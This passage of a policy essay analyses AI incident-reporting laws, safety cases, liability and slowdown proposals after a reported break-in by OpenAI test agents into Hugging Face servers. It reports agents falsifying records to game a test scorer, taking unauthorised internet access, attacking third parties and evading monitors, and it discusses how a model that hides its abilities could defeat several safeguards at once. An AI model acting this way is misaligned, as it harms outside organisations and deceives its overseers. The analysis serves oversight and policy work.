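SB 53 was already in force in July. It requires developers to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury. To qualify as the fourth kind, an incident has to meet every part of this test:

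- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring,
- it does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour,
- and the way it does so demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to make models deceive the company. They think the requirement of an increased risk of catastrophe is the hardest to meet. Their reading fits the law's wording better than KQED's, but it still leaves unclear whether the duty applied.

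Later evidence about deception didn't settle the question either. Outside reviewers examined records and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. But the falsifications were mostly aimed at the test's automatic scorer, and rarely seemed meant to deceive people. Arnold and Llerena object that companies may have to investigate in detail just to learn whether they must report, even though reports are meant to give the government information it lacks.

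California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the hack, which doesn't mean that OpenAI broke the law.

A report that complied with SB 53 might not have helped Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena say the law requires these reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary, and the statute, as published on Counsel Stack, exempts them from public records requests. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. This requirement can cover an unreleased model, but the summary may omit an accident that nobody foresaw.

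Suppose the law had instead required developers to report within 15 days of noticing that a model under test had gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI's team noticed this in late May, so the state would have known by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. An official with the power to demand an answer could then have asked whether OpenAI had fixed the problem and whether it was monitoring its tests.

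If a broad duty required companies to report every surprising test result, they might run easier tests or look less carefully at the results. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum testing standards to prevent this, and regular summaries for incidents that don't need an immediate response. They also want officials to have the power to investigate, because a first report will rarely include everything that later turns out to matter.

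OpenAI now supports part of this approach. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the Hugging Face incident would have been covered by SB 1047, the stronger bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. But even if it had covered the incident, it might not have prevented it, and Wiener has an interest in defending his earlier bill. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed.

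The Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers in October that it wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group plans a system for companies to give early warning of breaches. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so companies don't yet know exactly what to report or when.

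### The gap in the AI Kill Switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and cited the break-in as an example of what the bill should address. But the bill's definition of an incident probably would not cover it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to stay able to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. After such an incident, the department could order a company to slow, restrict or shut down the model. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

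Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The definition counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which may exclude the agents that broke into another company's servers, because they were taking a structured test. Without that limit, the break-in would have a good chance of qualifying, even without any deaths or major damage.

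The exclusion would probably still cover what OpenAI was doing. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that a test was no longer controlled once it reached a third party's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

It also isn't clear whether the bill covers the main model. A covered company must have made at least $500 million in the previous year from a system it offers to others, and a covered system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Broadband Breakfast describes the bill as covering only systems offered to outsiders, but the definition of a covered system mentions only the cost. A court might therefore apply the bill to an expensive unreleased model at a company that also sells a qualifying one.

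The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since testers need to provoke bad behaviour without requiring a federal report every time they succeed. The draft is also dated 13 July, three days before the break-in became public, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out. Congress could fix the problem by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. The department couldn't make that change through the bill's annual updates, which cover the definitions of companies and systems but not of incidents.

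By late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in January. Even with a wider definition, the shutdown power might not have helped much in July, because OpenAI could stop its tests itself and began doing so on 19 July, when it noticed the suspicious activity. The delay was in noticing the activity and understanding how serious it was.

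### What happened without a legal duty

Many of the relevant rules hadn't started by July, including New York's law, the EU's enforcement powers and the White House accord. The incidents up to then therefore can't show that those rules failed.

Much of what the public now knows also came from voluntary action. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models, to examine the Hugging Face case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices and access to more than a thousand unredacted records. The investigators, who took no payment, found that about 1,200 agents had shared messages and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

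The reviewers could read the agents' private reasoning, which goes well beyond the access the Illinois audit law guarantees. But they looked mostly at 7–13 July, and Greenblatt (2026) explains that they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important beyond what they noted. The review is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but not about whether managers should have acted in June.

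The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log these incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. A regulator could require this and let the investigators also examine managers' decisions.

OpenAI also accepted large setbacks to its plans. It paused some training in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested new safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) describes a stronger example, in which the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given. OpenAI did this without a licensing agency, though an agency might have made the same decision.

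This is the best evidence in the year's events for relying on developers. They know their models, and a public disaster would hurt them badly. But OpenAI made these decisions while politicians and the press were watching it closely, after its agents had broken into another company. A less cautious company, or OpenAI in a quieter year, might have released the model.

### What each instrument could have changed

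A compute rule could have given officials a list of developers to watch before July, but they didn't need one to know that OpenAI and Anthropic were at the frontier. The rule also couldn't have shown that OpenAI was running tests without adequate monitoring. It would be more useful for identifying a developer nobody had heard of, but the companies in the table were all already known.

An annual audit might have caught the warning signs if it had come at the right time. The break-in came 46 days after the first sign of unauthorised internet access, on 26 May, so an audit on a random day of the year would have had about a 13% chance (46/365) of falling in that period. But an auditor could have noticed in any month that OpenAI's monitors didn't cover its hacking tests, though in a compliance audit she might have had no reason to mention it.

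Evaluators working inside the company all year would have had a much better chance of seeing the signs. They would also have needed access to test records and someone with the authority to stop the tests. OpenAI's internal team saw something in late May, so having someone inside the company notice wasn't enough.

A licence covering internal tests could have changed the outcome most directly, by requiring monitoring and stronger isolation before OpenAI ran the model with reduced safeguards. The licence might still have failed, because the agents used previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, and an inspector in June could have approved it in good faith.

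### Six cases are too few

The table lists six cases, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed or undisclosed. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, Meta and several other developers had disclosed no such incident, but that this didn't mean they had none. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major companies, though these weren't necessarily break-ins.

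Even a complete count would vary by chance. Suppose companies have six incidents a year on average, the incidents are independent, and a new law has no effect. There is still a 15% chance of three or fewer incidents in the law's first year, which would look as if the law had cut them by at least half.

Better reporting can also make a successful law look like a failure, as with the factories' pollution reports. If a law cut the true number of incidents from 20 to 10 but raised the share that became public from 30% to 90%, the published count would rise from six to nine. Anthropic's three incidents came to light because the company searched its records, and a developer that never searched would appear to have had fewer incidents.

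Regulators can measure response times more easily. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An inspector could send a realistic test alert on a weekend and time how long staff take to pause the activity.

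## How should a package of rules be judged?

Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has decided not to rely on isolation alone to contain its models, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection meant to back each other up. Lawmakers who combine licences, audits and compute rules hope for the same effect, but they get it only if one rule still works when another fails.

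### When several rules are better than one

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous models, and any one of them can stop a model by itself. If their misses are independent, the chance that a dangerous model gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

But rules often depend on each other, like the five steps in the chain described earlier. A compute rule may decide which models get an audit, and a licensing official may act only on what the auditor finds. All three rules then have to work to stop a dangerous model, which happens 73% of the time (0.9³). The other 27% of dangerous models get through, 270 times as many as when any one of the rules can stop a model on its own.

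Many proposals for frontier AI connect the rules in this way. A legislature can weaken the connection by letting an official examine a model below the compute threshold, as the EU does, or act on an employee's warning without waiting for an audit.

Safeguards that can each act alone may still miss the same models. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose half of each safeguard's misses come from a single shared cause, such as a model that hides its abilities in every test. The shared cause defeats all three safeguards 5% of the time. The rest of the time each one misses about 5.3% of dangerous models independently, which keeps its total at 10%. The chance that all three miss is then

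0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%,

or about fifty times the figure for independent safeguards. Even if only a tenth of the misses had a shared cause, the joint figure would be about 1.1%, which is eleven times as high.

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 5%. A much worse one that misses half the dangerous models, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to 2.5%. Lawmakers adding a check should therefore care more about where it gets its information than about how well it performs alone.

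### What could defeat several AI safeguards at once

Test results are the most obvious shared cause of error. A developer's safety committee, its auditor and a licensing official may all read the same results, and if the model recognised the test and behaved differently, they may all reach the same wrong conclusion. Similarly, if one firm audits the company under state law and assesses its model for a federal licence, both reports depend on one team's judgement.

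Auditors from different organisations can still rely on the same source of information. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls them good choices in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models work against their developers, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by rewarding good results), Transluce will review the company's tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal activity. Their methods differ a lot, which should help. But each engagement begins with an agreed scope, and OpenAI supplies the models and records, so all four assessors could miss something that the records leave out.

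OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals limit its conclusions. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

A release date can also weaken several safeguards at once. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives months before the summer's incidents. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to run as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. A company in a hurry may shorten its tests, put off work on its monitors and leave security flaws open, even if separate teams are responsible for each.

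David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, argues that AI companies have far less redundancy than nuclear power or aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited a "kill switch" that failed to stop an agent. A shutdown mechanism is often the last safeguard in a company's plan, so it needs testing in conditions where the other safeguards have already failed.

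Regulators can look for shared weaknesses without waiting for an accident. They could plant 1,000 examples of dangerous behaviour in a company's records and run two monitors that each miss 10% of them. If the misses are independent, both monitors should miss about 10 of the same examples. If half the misses have a shared cause, both should miss about 53. Regulators could then measure how often the monitors fail together instead of assuming that they fail independently, though the test can't reveal a blind spot for behaviour that nobody thought to plant.

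### Eight steps for judging a package

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to examine a rule. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of attempts to put a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe, and recommends examining the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind the numbers. Someone who fears extinction has just as much reason to do this, because a rule is useful only if it interrupts one of those pathways.

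The following steps apply to one rule or to a whole package:

1. Name the harm, and say how much risk of it is tolerable.
2. Trace each route by which the harm could happen.
3. Mark which rule interrupts each route, and the evidence that it does.
4. Look for routes that no rule covers and for causes that could defeat several rules together.
5. Ask who can stop what, and how fast.
6. Compare the result with what would happen without the rules.
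7. Count the costs, including any risk that the rules push elsewhere.
8. Choose outcome measures that could show that the rules have failed.

The best place to block a route to harm may be outside AI law. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford policy brief, suggests that tighter control of the laboratories behind bioweapon production may reduce some biological risks more than rules on models would. It also notes that people can easily remove a model's safeguards. Someone who examined only the AI rules could wrongly conclude that nothing blocks this route, or could overlook the best way to block it.

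The eighth step should come before the law takes effect. Otherwise, the law's supporters can claim success whatever happens, by treating a rise in reported incidents as proof of better reporting and a fall as proof of safety.

### One route under two laws

Suppose the harm is that a model a developer uses for ordinary internal work breaks into an outside organisation, and that the tolerable risk is 1% per developer per year. The route to this harm starts when the developer trains a model that is good at hacking and sometimes exceeds its instructions. Employees connect it to their tools. The model then does something nobody authorised, gets past the developer's safeguards, and causes damage before anyone stops it. OpenAI says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable.

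A disclosure law would require the company to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A testing law would require outsiders to test the model before employees use it, and would let an official refuse or withdraw permission.

| Question | Disclosure only | Tests and a power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| What interrupts the route? | The company, if publicity makes it more careful | An official, before employees use the model |
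| What might escape? | Uses and incidents that the company leaves out | Models that hide what they can do or tend to do |
| Who can stop the model? | The company | The company or the official |
| How fast? | Within minutes, if someone is watching | Before use, but perhaps only after days once use has begun |
| What is the main cost? | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Delay to useful work, including security research |
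| Where could the risk move? | Into work the framework doesn't cover | Into work the company labels as training |
| What would show failure? | Outsiders keep finding serious incidents first | Models with planted dangers pass the tests |

The effect of the disclosure law depends largely on what the company chooses to include. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote with Californian and EU law in mind, applies its main risk process to models released outside the company. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight. An employee could therefore use a dangerous internal model that never went through the main process.

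Incident reports have a similar weakness. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* says OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public. The company had kept quiet about its agents' takeover of a German website because it didn't class the episode as a security incident. In September, OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour, starting with six cases, the earliest from October 2025. It warned that the reports don't show how often such behaviour happens.

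Disclosure can still reduce the risk. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies struggle to share details of their safety work with rivals in private, so they learn mostly from what others publish. A detailed report of one company's mistake could stop another from repeating it.

Some invented figures show how the two laws might compare. Without either law, the company has a 20% chance each year of using such a model internally, and its safeguards fail to contain it a quarter of the time, so the annual risk is 5%. If publicity leads the company to improve its safeguards so that they fail a fifth of the time, the risk falls to 4%.

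Under the testing law, suppose the tests catch 60% of the dangerous models and officials block 90% of those in time. The law then keeps out 54% of them, and the risk falls to

0.20 × 0.46 × 0.25 = 2.3%.

This assumes that the models that get past the law are no harder to contain than the ones it blocks. A model that can fool a test may also be better at evading the company's monitors. Suppose the company's safeguards fail against half of the models that get past the law. The risk would then be 4.6% (0.20 × 0.46 × 0.50), barely below the 5% without any law, because the company would have contained about 96% of the blocked models anyway. The stricter law would do less good than disclosure, and neither would reach the 1% target.

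I wouldn't want a legislator to choose disclosure because of this example, since every figure in it is made up.

A legislature can also require both. The example shows that a test adds most when it catches models the company's own safeguards would miss. Officials can check for this by planting the same dangers for the test and the safeguards to find.

An official who needs two days to issue an order can't stop an attack that may last only hours. Her power is useful mainly before employees start using the model, when they still need permission. Once they have started, the company has to watch the model and be able to stop it.

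The comparison with a world without the law also has to reflect what companies already do. OpenAI said in November that it monitors all internal uses of frontier models that involve tools, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use. A testing law would therefore change less at OpenAI than at a company with no such review, though it would also stop OpenAI from dropping the review in a bad year.

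Both laws could shift risk to work they don't cover. If a company needs permission for "internal use", it has a reason to call the same work "training". Guha and colleagues foresaw that a developer could also avoid a compute threshold by building several models below it and combining their outputs. An inspector could check for both by looking at what models have access to, whatever the company calls the work.

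### Making the developer argue for safety

A safety case is a structured argument that puts the burden of proof on the developer. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment. The developer has to explain why the risk is acceptable, and if the explanation fails, the work doesn't go ahead.

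The argument starts with a claim and breaks it into parts that evidence can support. For a training run, the claim might be that the chance of harm to an outside organisation is below one in 5,000. The developer could estimate that chance as

P(model tries) × P(it escapes, if it tries) × P(nobody stops it in time, if it escapes).

With values of 1%, 10% and 10%, the result is one in 10,000, and the claim holds. But if a model able to escape is also good at avoiding monitors, the last figure might be 50%. The result would then be one in 2,000, and the claim would fail. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence of how monitors perform when a model has already escaped, because their average performance could be misleading.

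Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It says a safety case should ideally give an argument, which others can check, that the probability of catastrophe is below some limit.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documents would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

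According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member would write a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to respond. The chief scientist and senior leaders for research and safety would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Auditors would get enough access to check the case.

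The dissent is meant to address the main criticism of safety cases, which is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. They look for supporting evidence and may never look for evidence against the claim. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made this objection in 2011, and the Nimrod's safety case is a good example. A dissent helps only if its author is free to be harsh and someone with power takes it seriously.

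Whether OpenAI's staff feel free to dissent is now in dispute. The company dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni said in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell from the two statements who is right, but a regulator could protect dissent either way by having someone outside the company write the opposing case.

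The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks following all of them would be a big improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give the board and technical staff vetoes, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management.

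Cotra's objection is more basic. She thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She therefore argues that outside investigators should produce and publish new evidence before they try to audit safety cases. This seems right for the broadest claims. For narrower claims, such as that a monitor catches a known kind of misbehaviour, a reviewer can already use a safety case to see which evidence is missing.

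Around the beginning of December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and requiring proof of safeguards has little force until someone other than the developer judges that proof.

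### Scorecards for rules and companies

Several groups have published ways to compare rules or companies. Guha and colleagues ask whether obeying a rule is possible, and whether it would reduce the harm it targets without making other harms worse. They applied these questions to disclosure, registration, licensing and audits, and found problems with all four. Licensing, for example, needs an agency with clear standards and expert staff, but fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were taking government jobs. They preferred to start with incident reports and government oversight of outside auditors.

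Of these yardsticks, their questions are the closest to the eight steps above. The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports their warning that auditors paid by the companies they audit may act as rubber stamps. The questions offer a way of thinking about rules, but they don't produce a score that anyone could compare with later harm.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a scorecard that gave 17 AI proposals a tick or a cross on 12 criteria, such as independent audits, limits on computation and a burden of proof on developers. President Biden's executive order has six ticks, a compromise version of the EU's AI Act has eight, and the institute's own proposal has 11. The only proposal with all 12 is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown of advanced AI development.

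The ticks record what a proposal contains, so an essay can score higher than a binding law. They also count equally, so a proposal gets as much credit for not calling for AI to replace humanity as for requiring audits. The Federal Aviation Administration got a tick on all six criteria the institute applied to it, yet it certified the 737 MAX. A scorecard like this is a reasonable way to find what a bill leaves out, but a high total isn't evidence that the bill would work.

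In December 2024 the institute first published its AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies' practices. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+ and OpenAI second with a C. A year later, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations. Openness may raise both a company's grade and its count of known incidents, so these disclosures don't prove the grades wrong.

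Ulurmak and Kurban's EvalSafetyGap framework reports three kinds of evidence separately instead of combining them into a single grade: a model's capabilities, how reliably it behaves, and what its developer discloses. If one company scores 90 for disclosure and 40 for behaviour, and another scores the reverse, both average 65, even though the first has a well-documented model that behaves badly. Ulurmak and Kurban try the framework on ten models using public documents, but they call the exercise exploratory and don't offer it as a ranking or a certificate.

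| Yardstick | What it assesses | Tested against later harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | Whether a type of rule fits the harm and is feasible | No |
| Future of Life Institute scorecard | What a proposal contains | No |
| AI Safety Index | Experts' view of a company's practices | No |
| Ulurmak and Kurban | Capability, behaviour and disclosure, separately | No |

An index of companies would be hard to test even with perfect records. With seven companies, the rank correlation between grades and incidents would have to reach about 0.79 before the usual statistical test could distinguish it from chance. The publishers could get more data by predicting smaller outcomes, such as which companies will catch the most planted misbehaviour or pause fastest after a realistic alert. If companies with better grades did no better on those outcomes, customers and lawmakers would have good reason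 to ignore the grades.

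## Are these rules necessary, and what would others add?

Anyone who thinks licences, audits and compute rules are unnecessary or too weak has to describe what would keep AI safe in their place or what should be added to them. A person can hold both views, such as by thinking that licences add little and that only a worldwide ban would work. Any alternative has to meet the same test as the rules, which is whether it would be enough by itself.

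### Promises instead of laws

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praises the voluntary White House accord for avoiding the usual problems of government licensing. It argues mainly that AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules, but that the government can still enforce a public promise, since the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could punish a company that breaks one. An outside auditor might also find a flaw before it hurts anyone, and the audit would help a court tell recklessness from an accident.

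Cato's alternative still relies on audits. Cato objects to the government licensing the auditors, so its argument doesn't support the idea that AI would be safe without outside checks.

Cato itself raises the best objection, which is that the accord covers only the companies that signed it, and a developer that becomes important next year may decide not to sign. Cato suggests that courts could come to treat the accord as the normal standard of care, so that a company outside it would lose lawsuits for falling short. It admits that this would take time, because somebody has to bring a case and a court has to decide it. If the harm is catastrophic, the first case might come only after it has happened.

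In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has a reason to promise only what it can easily deliver. It can also withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

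Voluntary rules don't necessarily leave companies freer than binding ones. Cato worries that the accord is so vague about standards and penalties that the executive branch could punish companies with little justification. A licensing law with written criteria might restrain officials more.

### Making developers pay for the harm

Under ordinary fault-based liability, an injured person has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability the company pays even if it was careful.

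In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes strict liability for the most dangerous AI systems, those that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. A self-driving car would not be covered because it is autonomous but narrow. A developer could also avoid strict liability by making a good enough safety case. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any one responsible party. Some executives could also face criminal liability.

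Aguirre believes companies take these risks because the public bears most of them. He thinks legislators could change this quickly, since developers are already liable for damage they cause and a clearer law wouldn't need detailed technical standards.

The main difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only

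0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million.

Spending $200 million on a safeguard that removed the risk would lose the company money, even though the safeguard would be worth much more than that to the public. The company also couldn't be held liable for human extinction, because no one would be left to sue it.

Aguirre's answers are personal liability for executives and court orders that halt a dangerous activity before it does harm. Both would help, but a judge deciding whether to halt a training run or accept a safety case has the same gaps in evidence as a licensing official. Aguirre says liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks to the public. He wants it first because it is fast, but he also wants licences and compute caps.

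Amodei would keep fault-based liability and add regulation. He rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety, and Mowshowitz quotes that passage and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. So nobody in this group claims that lawsuits would be enough.

### Resilience before restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to making a full case against licensing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that, as with earlier technologies, people will probably adopt AI gradually and keep control of important decisions. They would put resilience first, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it.

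Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), gives examples of defences. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders better, and governments could track dangerous materials. Hospitals, schools and power grids could get help using AI to find their own security flaws. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, and some also work against attackers who don't use AI.

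Narayanan and Kapoor call licences, export controls and bans on open models "nonproliferation", and think they all fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore a licensing requirement. They say that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction delays the spread of a capability by a few months at most. A country that relied on such restrictions could be badly exposed after a single leak. If everyone depends on a few licensed models, a flaw in one also affects everyone at once.

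They concede that a few months could be useful to defenders. They also say that both sides of the debate support transparency and auditing requirements. They mainly object to licences and to compute rules meant to keep models scarce.

Restrictions reduce the number of groups that can try to cause a disaster with AI, and resilience reduces each group's chance of success. Suppose ten groups try each year, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 9.6%. Better defences that halve each group's chance bring it down to 4.9%. But if the models become easy to get and 100 groups try, it rises to 39% even with the better defences. Restrictions are therefore useful for as long as they keep the number of attackers low.

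Resilience is least convincing against a model that acts on aims nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid with an estimated 2% chance of hitting the Earth. Better measurements can show whether it will hit. They also expect organisations to give a system important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones.

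The Hugging Face break-in counts against that last argument, because the agents took access that nobody had decided to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that deception is an engineering problem, that AI also helps to detect it, and that other defences stand between a misbehaving model and a disaster. The modest damage in July fits their view, but it also fits the opposing view, since the agents may have been unable to do more. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong essay, makes a similar objection about the economy. It says some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, but argues that gradual effects so far don't show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies.

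Narayanan and Kapoor don't present resilience as a guarantee. It requires many agencies and industries to coordinate, which they say the American government does badly. They also admit that promoting competition and open models, as their programme proposes, might make it harder to control a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people). They would promote both cautiously and be ready to change course.

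### Buying time for an unsolved problem

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A regulator can make every developer use the best method available, but if no method works on very capable models, the danger remains even if every developer complies. The regulator could refuse every licence until someone finds a method that works, but the licensing law would then be a ban.

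Some people value regulation mainly because it could allow more time for safety work. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wants development to slow down while models are at around the human level, so that companies can test them and improve their alignment methods. Without that time, he thinks companies will more likely than not build superintelligent machines that are misaligned and can hide it.

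Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the best-known call for a slowdown that September. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to help build its own successors, so progress was speeding up, and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was as misaligned but more capable could take over computers across the whole internet. His plan had three steps:

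1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then couldn't plan or deceive well enough to be worth studying for those faults. Today's models can, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

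The amount of slowing needed depends on how near the danger is. If models would reach a critical level in two years at the current pace, cutting the pace by a third would give researchers three years, and halving it would give them four. Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Nearly nine six-week delays would be needed to gain a year.

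If alignment needs ten years of work, none of these figures is enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't. Amodei replies that the company would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. But if a model hides its aims, the company may see no reason to change its mind. Amodei's November proposals partly answer this objection, since they would require companies to reach set safety thresholds before advancing further. Such a condition suits the problem better than a fixed delay when nobody knows how long the research will take, though someone still has to judge whether a company has met it.

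A slowdown also has to include the main competitors. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's view that, because laws take time, companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the plan, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI.

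Congress could overrule the president, but only with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. According to Wiblin, Democrats will have 56 and at least 250 in the new Congress. Even voting together, they would need 11 more senators and as many as 40 more representatives. Wiblin guesses that winning those votes would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in, and he wants people to draft good laws before it happens.

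### Forbidding the most dangerous systems

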